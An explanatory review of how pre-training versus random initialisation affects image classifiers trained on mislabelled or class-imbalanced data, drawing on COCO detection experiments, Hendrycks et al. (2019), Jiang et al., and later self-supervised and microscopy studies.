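# Pre-trained and randomly initialised networks under label corruption and class imbalance, and what standard accuracy can hide

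## What is being compared, and what can be wrong with the training data?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples, each an image with a label attached. The weights' starting values can be random or come from a network that has already learned from other data.

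Does starting from pre-trained rather than random weights change what a network learns when some training labels are wrong or some classes have very few examples? If so, would accuracy after training on clean, balanced data reveal the difference? *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared the two starting points on clean data, and *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) extended the comparison to flawed data.

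### How training works

For each image, the network produces one probability per class. A loss function turns those probabilities and the recorded label into a single number, the loss, which is high when the network gave the recorded label a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the recorded label's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

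The training program then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this for a small batch of images at a time. In the notation of Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, one step is

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the average loss over the batch

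The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and η is the learning rate, which controls the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Training from random weights often takes a hundred epochs or more. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network usually takes fewer epochs and uses a smaller learning rate.

That formula does not include the true label. Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.6, and the training step pushes the weights strongly towards the wrong answer. A large network trained for long enough can learn to reproduce such labels one by one. Memorisation means fitting the wrong or untypical labels of individual training examples, where those labels follow no rule.

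### Random and pre-trained starting points

Random initialisation draws each weight from a distribution centred on zero, with a spread that depends on the size of the layer. The weights are random because units in a layer that all started with the same weights would receive the same updates and stay identical. Random weights hold no information about images, so a network trained from scratch has to learn everything from the target data, including its errors.

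Pre-training means training a network on other data or another objective before training it on the target task. The oldest common form for images is supervised pre-training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network learns to sort them into 1,000 categories, and its final weights become the starting point for a different task.

Self-supervised pre-training uses the images but no labels. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022) study two such methods, MoCo v2 and SimSiam, in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*. Both make two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours, and train the network to produce similar internal descriptions of both copies. MoCo v2 also trains the network to make the descriptions of different images less similar.

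Image-text pre-training uses captions as its training signal. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text. Given a batch of N images with their captions, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. The trained model can then classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP is a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

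### Which weights change afterwards

A classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which holds nearly all the weights, turns an image into a list of numbers. The head, the last layer, turns that list into one score per class. A new task generally has new classes, so a pre-trained network starts fine-tuning with a randomly initialised head in place of its old one.

Full fine-tuning, which Hendrycks and colleagues used, updates every weight. Linear probing trains only the head and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. ResNet-18, a common small network, has about 11 million weights, but a head for ten classes has only 5,130.

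Parameter-efficient methods fall between these extremes and change or add a relatively small number of weights throughout the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes a weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%.

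### Wrong labels

Label corruption is the presence of wrong labels in the training set, and the corruption rate is the share of labels that are wrong. The standard way to describe it is a matrix C with one row and one column per class, where the entry C_ij is the probability that an image of true class i is labelled j. Each row adds up to one, and the diagonal gives the share of correct labels in each class. If the data are clean, the diagonal is all ones and every other entry is zero.

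Symmetric corruption spreads the errors evenly over the other classes. With three classes and a corruption rate ε, the matrix is:

| True class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as dog | Recorded as truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 − ε | ε/2 | ε/2 |
| Dog | ε/2 | 1 − ε | ε/2 |
| Truck | ε/2 | ε/2 | 1 − ε |

At ε = 0.3, 70% of the cats keep their label, 15% are relabelled as dogs and 15% as trucks. With K classes, each wrong label has probability ε/(K − 1).

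Papers define the strength of label corruption differently, so the same stated rate can mean different shares of wrong labels. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) never replace a label with the true class, so their stated rate is the share of wrong labels. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same procedure in their text, but their formula, C = (1 − s)I + s11ᵀ/K, replaces the label with probability s by a draw from all K classes, including the true one. (I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and 11ᵀ is a matrix full of ones.) The share of wrong labels is then s(K − 1)/K, so a strength of 0.6 means 54% wrong labels with ten classes and 59.4% with a hundred. At s = 1 the labels carry no information, though one in K is still right by chance.

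Class-dependent corruption has unequal off-diagonal entries. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which is more likely to be mislabelled as "cat" than as "fish". In the extreme case, pair corruption, all the errors from one class go to a single other class. A given corruption rate then does more damage to the signal, because the wrong label outnumbers the right one once the rate passes 50%. Under symmetric corruption with ten classes, the right label stays the most common until the rate reaches 90%.

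Both kinds are synthetic, meaning that a researcher corrupts correct labels by a known rule. In both, the chance of an error depends on the class and not on the particular image. Human errors also depend on the image, since a blurred truck is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with three workers per image. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. A third version, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, has an error rate of 40%, but it is a deliberate worst case and does not represent ordinary annotation.

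The mistakes were concentrated among classes that look alike, such as trucks and automobiles. Human error can also make a balanced dataset look imbalanced. In the hundred-class version of the data, every class truly has 500 training images, but workers chose "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times.

Web-search errors arise when a program collects images by querying a search engine and uses the query as the label. Jiang and colleagues gathered 212,588 such images, had three to five people check each one, and used the wrong ones to build training sets with ten chosen corruption rates from 0 to 80%. They kept each label and replaced the image, whereas the synthetic procedure keeps the image and changes the label. The wrong images tend to resemble the right ones, and many show things that belong to none of the classes. The matrix C has no row for those images because it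 only covers images whose true class is on the list.

A correction method is a training procedure designed to reduce the harm done by wrong labels. Some estimate C and use the estimate to adjust the loss.

### Rare classes

Class imbalance is a different defect, in which some classes have far more examples than others, though every label can be correct. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) defines the imbalance ratio as the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. In a training set of 1,000 cats, 100 dogs and 10 trucks, the ratio is 100. Cats are the head class and trucks are the tail class, and a dataset with many rare classes is called long-tailed. Training on such data favours the head, and ten pictures may also be too few to learn what a truck looks like.

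The ratio is a crude summary. A set of 1,000 cats, 1,000 dogs and 10 trucks also has a ratio of 100, although only one class is small. Papers also define the term differently. The 2022 paper on self-supervised learning divides the size of the smallest class by that of the largest, so 100 becomes 0.01. Hendrycks and colleagues use "imbalance ratio" for a parameter that shapes the curve of class sizes between a fixed largest and a fixed smallest class. In all their experiments, the largest class is 20 times the size of the smallest.

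Re-balancing is the general name for remedies that make rare classes count for more, by changing the sampling, the loss or the outputs.

### Measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on correctly labelled test data after training on uncorrupted, balanced data. It is what "standard accuracy" means from here on.

Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly. Macro accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If the test set has the same class proportions as the example above, a program that always answers "cat" scores 90% overall and 33% macro. On a balanced test set, the two measures are equal.

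Peak accuracy is the best test accuracy reached at any time in training. Final accuracy is the accuracy when training ends.

The area under the error curve summarises test error across a range of corruption rates, and lower is better. Hendrycks and colleagues trained at eleven corruption rates from 0 to 1, joined the test errors with straight lines and took the area beneath, which is the average error over the range.

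### The main datasets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes them as labelled subsets of a collection of 80 million tiny images. Training on them takes little compute, and almost all their labels are correct, so researchers can corrupt labels or remove images from some classes by known amounts.

ImageNet is a database of some 14 million images, but "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to the 2012 edition of a competition built on it, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The organisers collected candidate images from search engines and had several paid workers vote on each, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A manual check of 1,500 test images found five errors. The official test labels are not public,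 so researchers typically report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images instead, a practice noted in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). For pre-training, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika used ImageNet images shrunk to the size of CIFAR images.

COCO is used for harder tasks than naming one object, such as object detection, where a network must draw a box around each object and name it, and segmentation, where it must mark each object's exact outline. For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) collected everyday scenes with several objects in each and had workers trace 2.5 million objects.

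Clothing1M consists of about a million pictures from online shops. Song and colleagues report an estimate that 38.5% of its labels are wrong. These errors occurred naturally, so researchers cannot vary their rate.

In *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) built an imbalanced dataset, ImageNet-LT, by removing images from ImageNet until the class sizes formed a long tail. They kept the test set balanced and reported accuracy separately for classes with more than 100 training images, with 20 to 100, and with fewer than 20.

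iNaturalist is long-tailed because volunteers photograph some species far more often than others. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017), in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*, measured an imbalance ratio of 435 in the first edition, against 1.78 for ImageNet. Long-tail research generally uses the 2018 edition, whose classes have between 2 and 1,000 images each, according to *Rethinking the Value of Labels for Improving Class-Imbalanced Learning* (2020). Both long-tailed sets are still used, for instance in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026).

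| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Largest / smallest class | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | Controlled corruption and imbalance |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 / 500 | Controlled corruption and imbalance |
| ImageNet (2012) | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 1,300 / 732 | Pre-training |
| COCO | 91 | 328,000 (including test images) | – | Detection and segmentation |
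| Clothing1M | 14 | About 1 million | – | Real label errors |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 115,846 | 1,280 / 5 | Artificial long tail |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 437,513 | 1,000 / 2 | Natural long tail |

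## Does pre-training matter when the data are clean and plentiful?

By 2017, most object detectors started from ImageNet weights, and researchers were asking how much a larger pre-training set would add. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pre-trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million automatically labelled images. Fine-tuning from those weights gave 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 77.5% from random weights, so pre-training helped even with 1.2 million target images. On COCO, replacing ImageNet weights with JFT weights raised the detection score from 34.3 to 36.7. But in a side experiment where the target task was JFT-300M itself, a network with ImageNet weights led a randomly initialised one only for the first 15 million steps.

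Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared fine-tuning pre-trained networks with training from scratch across 16 architectures and 12 classification datasets. Fine-tuning was more accurate in 189 of the 192 combinations, but on two datasets the margin was tiny. Their best network for Stanford Cars reached 93.3% with pre-training and 92.7% from scratch, and on a set of aircraft photographs it reached 89.0% and 88.8%. Both datasets have fewer than 10,000 training images, so plentiful data cannot explain the near-tie. A more likely reason is that ImageNet's labels are too broad for these tasks. It has 10 car classes, while Stanford Cars separates 196 by make, model and year. Pre-training still saved time on average across the datasets, with fine-tuning coming close to its best accuracy after 26 epochs and training from scratch after 444.

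### The COCO experiment

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) asked whether a standard detector needs pre-training. They used Mask R-CNN, which does object detection and segmentation, and started its backbone, or feature extractor, from either ImageNet weights or random ones.

The measure was average precision (AP), the detection counterpart of clean accuracy. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted sideways by 20, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. The evaluation program goes through the predictions from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found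 so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. COCO's main score, on a scale of 0 to 100, averages AP over all classes and over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, of which the shifted box would pass four.

He and colleagues made only two changes to the detector's usual training. The first was to the normalisation method. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch. Detectors need large images, so only two fitted on each processor, and statistics from two images are unreliable. Fine-tuning usually avoids this problem by reusing statistics from pre-training, but a randomly initialised network has none. The team instead used either group normalisation, which works on one image at a time, or a form of batch normalisation that pools images across processors. They made the same change to the pre-trained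 networks, which also improved.

The second change was longer training. The "1×" schedule is 90,000 steps of 16 images each. Fine-tuning typically uses 1× or 2×, and 2× is about 24 epochs on COCO's 118,000 training images. The team tried schedules up to 6×, or about 72 epochs. They kept the remaining settings, which earlier researchers had chosen for pre-trained networks. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the AP scores were:

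| Schedule | 2× | 3× | 4× | 5× | 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| Pre-trained | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| Lead of pre-training | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

If training had stopped at 2×, pre-training would have seemed to add 3.5 points. The deeper ResNet-101 showed the same pattern. When trained from scratch, it was 3.6 points behind its pre-trained counterpart at 2× but 0.5 ahead at 6×. A much larger network, with several refinements to the detector, scored 50.9 from scratch and 50.3 with pre-training. An older design with no normalisation layers scored 35.2 from scratch and 35.6 with pre-training. Gaps this small, in both directions, are best treated as ties.

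Training from scratch had a clearer advantage where precise location mattered. At an overlap threshold of 0.75, it led by 1.0 point with ResNet-50 and 0.8 with ResNet-101. In locating points on the human body, such as joints, it matched pre-training on the 2× schedule, with no extra training. He and colleagues suggest that learning to classify whole images teaches a network little about exact positions.

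### Is the longer schedule fair?

Giving one side three times as many steps looks like an unfair advantage. He and colleagues reply that the short schedule is the unfair one, because it ignores the training that the pre-trained network has already had. That network learned edges and textures from ImageNet, and a random one must learn them from COCO. They counted what each network sees in total, assuming 100 epochs of pre-training on 1.28 million images. Their assumptions about image sizes and objects per image give roughly these totals:

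| Seen during all training | Pre-training, then 2× fine-tuning | From scratch, 6× |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 131 million | 8.5 million |
| Objects | 148 million | 60 million |
| Pixels | 9.5 trillion | 9.1 trillion |

The totals match only when counted in pixels, because COCO images are about 20 times the size of the ImageNet ones. By the other two counts, the network trained from scratch used far less data and still caught up with the pre-trained one.

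This is a good argument about how well a network can eventually perform from each starting point. It is less informative about the computation needed in practice, since one pre-training run serves many later tasks and the weights are free to download. He and colleagues accept this and list faster research among the lasting benefits of pre-training.

### Where parity breaks down

The team then trained on smaller subsets of COCO. For each subset, they searched for the settings that best suited the pre-trained network and used them for the randomly initialised network too, which favoured pre-training.

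| Training set | Pre-trained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, 118,000 images | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| COCO, 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| COCO, 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| COCO, 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| COCO, 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, 15,000 | 82.7 | 77.6 |

Randomly initialised networks still matched pre-trained ones when trained on 10,000 images, less than a tenth of COCO, but no longer did at 3,500. At 1,000 images, tuning the settings separately for random initialisation raised the score only from 3.5 to 5.4.

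On PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, 15,000 images were not enough for parity, but they contain fewer labelled objects than the 10,000-image COCO set. PASCAL VOC has about 2.3 objects per image, against about 7 in COCO, which gives roughly 35,000 in total. That falls between the 25,000 in the 3,500-image COCO set and the 70,000 in the 10,000-image set, the range where parity fails on COCO. PASCAL VOC also has 20 classes to COCO's 80, and He and colleagues suspect that both differences matter.

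### What the experiment showed about overfitting

Overfitting means doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones. He et al. concluded that pre-training does not necessarily reduce overfitting "unless we enter a very small data regime", although many researchers had assumed that it acts as a regulariser, which is anything that discourages overfitting.

The evidence comes from the smaller training sets. With 35,000 images and the original settings, the pre-trained network overfitted. New settings fixed this, and the randomly initialised network then did equally well with the same settings and no extra regularisation. With only 1,000 images, both networks reached a similarly low training loss, but the pre-trained one scored almost three times as high on new images. So pre-training did reduce overfitting once data were scarce enough.

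In all these runs, He and colleagues used the COCO and PASCAL VOC labels as they came. They varied the number of images, the architecture, the schedule and the task, but not the share of wrong labels or the balance between classes. Their conclusion about overfitting therefore covers only networks trained on mostly correct labels. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika tested in 2019 what happens when fitting the training set means fitting errors. The 1,000-image result is also a reason to expect trouble with rare classes, which can have few examples even in a large dataset.

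### Later tests on COCO

Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, repeated the comparison with a stronger network and trained every model until it stopped improving. They also varied data augmentation, the random flipping, cropping, rescaling and recolouring of training images. Pre-training raised the score by 0.3 AP with the weakest augmentation, but lowered it by 1.0 AP with the strongest, from 44.3 to 43.3. On a ResNet-50, supervised pre-training and self-supervised pre-training with a method called SimCLR each lowered the score by 0.7 AP.

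The amount of data mattered here too. With a fifth of COCO's labels, about 24,000 images, pre-training raised AP from 30.7 to 33.3. He and colleagues had found that networks with and without pre-training tied at 10,000 images, so the amount of data needed to match pre-training is not fixed for COCO and probably depends on the network and the training recipe. On a PASCAL segmentation task with 1,500 training images, Zoph and colleagues report a score of 41.5% without pre-training and more than 85% with it.

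The extra images helped even where pre-training did not. A detector trained on COCO labelled the ImageNet images, and training a second detector on both sets raised AP by 1.3 under the strongest augmentation. Zoph and colleagues suspect that pre-training does worse because its features are learned without regard to the later task, and that features suited to ImageNet may discard information about position.

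A year later, a team that included all three authors of the 2018 paper found a kind of pre-training that did beat a random start. Li, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, used vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine information across them. They tuned the main settings separately for each starting point and allowed up to 400 epochs from scratch, against 100 for fine-tuning. The best AP scores were:

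| Starting point | Base-size network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| Supervised ImageNet | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| MoCo v3 (matches altered copies of an image) | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| BEiT (predicts hidden patches) | 49.8 | 53.3 |
| MAE (predicts hidden patches) | 50.3 | 53.3 |

Networks trained from random weights again beat those with supervised pre-training, though they needed about four times as much training on COCO. But pre-training a network to fill in hidden parts of images gave a clear gain, which grew with the size of the network. More training would probably not have closed the gap, since the randomly initialised networks were generally starting to overfit by 400 epochs. The better networks missed fewer objects and placed boxes more accurately, but all five were about equally good at naming the objects they found. This fits the 2018 suggestion that ImageNet classification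 does not teach position. The parity found in 2018 therefore holds for some kinds of pre-training but not all.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Leading detectors now rely on pre-training. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a self-supervised network with 7 billion weights. With those weights frozen and a 100-million-weight detector trained on top, it reached 65.6 AP on COCO, a record at the time. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) built a fast detector on the earlier DINOv2 and passed 60 AP, which they believe was a first for a real-time system. According to *Le-DETR* (2026), earlier real-time DETR detectors used backbones pre-trained on about 5 million images, while Le-DETR is designed to need only ImageNet's one million. These papers compare pre-trained systems with one another, so they do not measure how far a randomly initialised detector would fall behind if it were given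 equal care and computing power.

Outside ordinary photographs, the evidence is mixed. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that models trained only on the target data matched or beat most of the foundation models they tested in genomics, satellite imaging and time series. On 18 genomics tasks, their method, which also searched for a suitable architecture and tuned its training, averaged 0.761, compared with 0.725 for the best foundation model. A standard network without that search averaged 0.694, below several foundation models. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the starting weights.

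Two studies of time series isolate the effect of pre-training, and they disagree about how much it helps. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares seven pre-trained models with randomly initialised copies of the same architectures, using frozen features for classification. Only one pre-trained model had a statistically significant advantage individually, but the seven together had a modest, significant advantage. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) tests forecasting, with pre-trained weights taken from language models. The randomly initialised networks stopped improving early, at a higher loss, while the pre-trained ones were still improving when training ended. On COCO, by contrast, the randomly initialised networks kept improving until they matched the pre-trained ones.

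Pre-training also did better in the most direct recent test on images. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026), in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, trained two architectures to identify cell types in microscope images, starting each from both pre-trained and random weights. They used the same data splits, augmentation and optimiser for both, gave the randomly initialised networks a longer training schedule, and ran each experiment three times.

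| Network | Measure | From scratch | Pre-trained | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | Accuracy | 88.0% | 91.4% | 3.4 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | Macro-F1 | 85.1% | 89.3% | 4.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | 87.8% | 90.5% | 2.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Macro-F1 | 84.8% | 88.2% | 3.4 |

A pre-trained network with about a seventh of EfficientNet-B5's weights reached 90.0% accuracy, ahead of both networks trained from scratch. Graemer and Di Caprio note that their dataset is large for microscopy but still too small to train big transformers from scratch. Pre-training improved accuracy less than it improved macro-F1, which combines precision and recall within each class and then, like macro accuracy, averages over the classes. Larger improvements in the rarer cell types would produce this pattern, though the two measures also differ in other ways.

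## How much does pre-training help when training labels are wrong?

With clean labels, a randomly initialised network can often catch up with a pre-trained one by training for longer. But a network tends to fit broad patterns first and individual errors later, so when labels are wrong, its accuracy on new images can rise and then fall as training continues. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much difference pre-training makes when labels are wrong, and later papers still cite their result as evidence that it helps.

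### The 2019 experiment

The main network was a 40-2 Wide Residual Network, which has 40 layers and twice as many channels per layer as the basic design. One copy started from random weights, and another trained on the shrunken ImageNet images before training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The networks used ordinary cross-entropy with no correction method. The table gives the area under the error curve over the eleven corruption strengths (lower is better).

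| Network | Pre-training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | None | 28.7 | 55.4 |
| Wide ResNet | ImageNet | 15.9 | 39.1 |
| Wide ResNet | ImageNet without 153 related classes | 14.5 | – |
| Wide ResNet | Places365 | 19.3 | 49.5 |
| All Convolutional Network | None | 23.7 | 46.5 |
| All Convolutional Network | ImageNet | 14.8 | 41.0 |

ImageNet pre-training cut the Wide ResNet's average error by 45% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100. It helped more than a correction method called Forward, which had average errors of 25.5% and 52.6% when the network was trained from random weights.

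These percentages slightly understate the benefit of pre-training because they include corruption strength 1, where it cannot help. The corruption formula can redraw the true class, so the labels at that strength are purely random, and any network should be wrong about 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100. The error at strength 1 has a weight of 0.05, half the width of the last interval, so it adds 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 points to every CIFAR-10 area. Without those points, pre-training reduces the area from 24.2 to 11.4, or by 53%.

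With pre-training, error rises more slowly as corruption increases, until it bends sharply upwards at high strengths. The smaller area under the error curve is therefore not explained only by better performance on clean labels. The average over all strengths could not show this, because a network that was better only on clean labels would also have a smaller area.

The lower rows of the table show whether the gain depends on particular data or a particular network. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog and types of truck, so pre-training on it might in effect supply correct labels for CIFAR-10's own classes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore removed 153 related classes and pre-trained again. The area was 14.5, which is 1.4 points better than with all the classes. Removing relevant classes should not help, so this difference is probably chance, and gaps of that size elsewhere in the table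 are weak evidence.

Pre-training helped in every comparison, but the size of the gain depended on the pre-training data and the network. Pre-training on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, produced about three-quarters of the gain that ImageNet did on CIFAR-10, but only about a third on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, pre-training improved the All Convolutional Network by 5.5 points and the Wide ResNet by 16.3.

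### Did the pre-trained networks simply stop sooner?

The randomly initialised Wide ResNet trained for 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1, while the pre-trained one trained for 10 epochs at 0.001. Multiplying epochs by learning rate gives a crude measure of how far the weights can move, and by that measure the pre-trained network's weights could move only a thousandth as far. It may have had too little training to memorise many wrong labels, regardless of its initial weights. The randomly initialised network had plenty of time to memorise them, although it used dropout, which switches off random units during training and usually discourages memorisation.

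Early stopping is an old remedy for wrong labels, and the gap might have been smaller if Hendrycks and colleagues had stopped the randomly initialised network at its best epoch. They regard the short schedule as part of the benefit of pre-training, because a pre-trained network needs only brief fine-tuning. They also trained a Wide ResNet for longer with 60% corruption and found that its accuracy eventually fell. This result counters the suggestion that more training would close the gap, as it did on COCO, but it does not show whether less training would have narrowed it.

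Jiang and colleagues provide a better test because they report peak accuracy, the accuracy each network would have if training stopped at the best point. In practice, nobody could identify that point without clean test labels, but the pre-trained and randomly initialised networks both get the same advantage.

They used Inception-ResNet-v2, a network with 54 million weights, and trained it from both starting points until it converged. The limit from random weights was 200 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 small images from 100 ImageNet classes, and 300 on Stanford Cars. Fine-tuning had half as many. Averaged over ten corruption rates from 0 to 80%, plain training gave these accuracies (the final figures are averages of the published results for each rate):

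| Dataset | Type of error | Peak, from scratch | Peak, pre-trained | Final, from scratch | Final, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | Symmetric | 58.3% | 82.3% | 49.7% | 63.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet | Web search | 64.9% | 81.6% | 57.3% | 75.1% |
| Stanford Cars | Symmetric | 53.8% | 70.0% | 52.7% | 63.6% |
| Stanford Cars | Web search | 77.7% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 81.5% |

Pre-training led at the peak in all four rows, by between 4.7 and 24.0 points, so early stopping cannot account for the whole advantage.

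The final accuracies show that the 2019 objection was still partly right, because pre-trained networks also memorise wrong labels if they train for long enough. With 80% symmetric corruption on Mini-ImageNet, the fine-tuned network's accuracy peaked at 76.1% and fell to 19.7% by the end of training. Under symmetric corruption, pre-training's average lead shrank from 24.0 points at the peak to 13.5 at the end on Mini-ImageNet, and from 16.2 to 10.9 on Cars. A short fine-tuning schedule therefore probably protected the pre-trained networks in the 2019 experiment, in addition to any benefit from their initial weights.

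### Had the network already trained on the right labels?

The Mini-ImageNet results have a separate problem, because the dataset's images and the pre-training data both come from ImageNet. The pre-trained network had probably already trained on many of the same images with their correct labels. If so, fine-tuning only had to recover a classification the network had already learned. This would explain why the fine-tuned network's peak accuracy fell by just 9 points between clean labels and 80% symmetric corruption, from 85.1% to 76.1%, while accuracy from scratch fell from 73.1% to 25.9%.

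Stanford Cars is the fairer test. ImageNet's car classes are too broad to give away its labels. The peak accuracies at five of the ten rates were:

| Corruption rate | Symmetric, from scratch | Symmetric, pre-trained | Web, from scratch | Web, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 69.9% | 81.3% | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| 40% | 40.4% | 69.3% | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 47.5% | 66.2% | 73.2% |
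| 80% | 3.1% | 16.1% | 43.3% | 60.0% |

With clean labels, the pre-trained and randomly initialised networks differ by less than a point, much as Kornblith and colleagues found on the same dataset. The gap grows to 29 points with 40% symmetric corruption and 38 points with 60%, so a comparison on clean labels alone would wrongly suggest that the choice of initialisation does not matter.

Some of this gap may come from a shortage of correctly labelled images. Cars has only about 42 training images per class, so a corruption rate of 60% leaves about 17 with the right label. He and colleagues had already found on COCO that pre-training helps most when correct examples are few. Corruption both reduces the number of correct examples and adds misleading ones, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects.

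The size of the gap also depends on how well the randomly initialised network is regularised. Jiang and colleagues chose its basic settings on clean data, and these may not suit corrupted data. When they tuned dropout at each corruption rate and allowed 100 more epochs, the network's average peak accuracy on Cars rose from 53.8% to 62.8% with symmetric errors and from 77.7% to 84.1% with web errors. The pre-trained network with tuned dropout scored 71.7% and 83.8%, so it kept a lead of about 9 points with symmetric errors but lost its lead with web errors. On Mini-ImageNet, dropout improved the randomly initialised network by only about a point, and the pre-trained network stayed far ahead.

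Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned seven architectures and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the corrupted data. For web errors, the correlation was 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Cars. They found no such correlation when they trained the same architectures from scratch. They advise starting from the best available network pre-trained on clean data.

### Pre-training on the target images without their labels

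ImageNet pre-training requires a large outside dataset with mostly correct labels. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) tested an alternative that needs neither outside images nor labels. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 training images for 100 epochs with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that, like MoCo v2, compares altered copies of images. Wrong labels cannot affect this stage because SimCLR doesn't use labels. They then trained the network on the corrupted labels.

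All the networks then had 10 epochs of supervised training with the same optimiser and learning rate, whereas the training schedules in 2019 were unequal. The corruption was symmetric, with each corrupted label replaced by one of the other classes uniformly at random, so the rates below are the actual shares of wrong labels. The accuracies are averages of five runs.

| Corruption rate | From scratch | ImageNet weights | SimCLR on CIFAR-10 |
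|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

SimCLR's lead over training from scratch grew from 5 points on clean labels to 30 at a corruption rate of 80%. The lead of ImageNet weights grew from 6 points to 14.5 at 60%, then fell back to 6 at 80%. Szczecina and colleagues write that ImageNet pre-training offers "little to no advantage" as corruption increases, but their figures come close to that only at 80%. ImageNet weights still did better on average at that rate, though the five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7 points.

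Barlow Twins, a second self-supervised method, gave similar gains to SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and larger ones on CIFAR-100. With 80% of CIFAR-100 labels wrong, accuracy was 9.7% when training from scratch, 23.0% after SimCLR pre-training and 30.9% after Barlow Twins pre-training.

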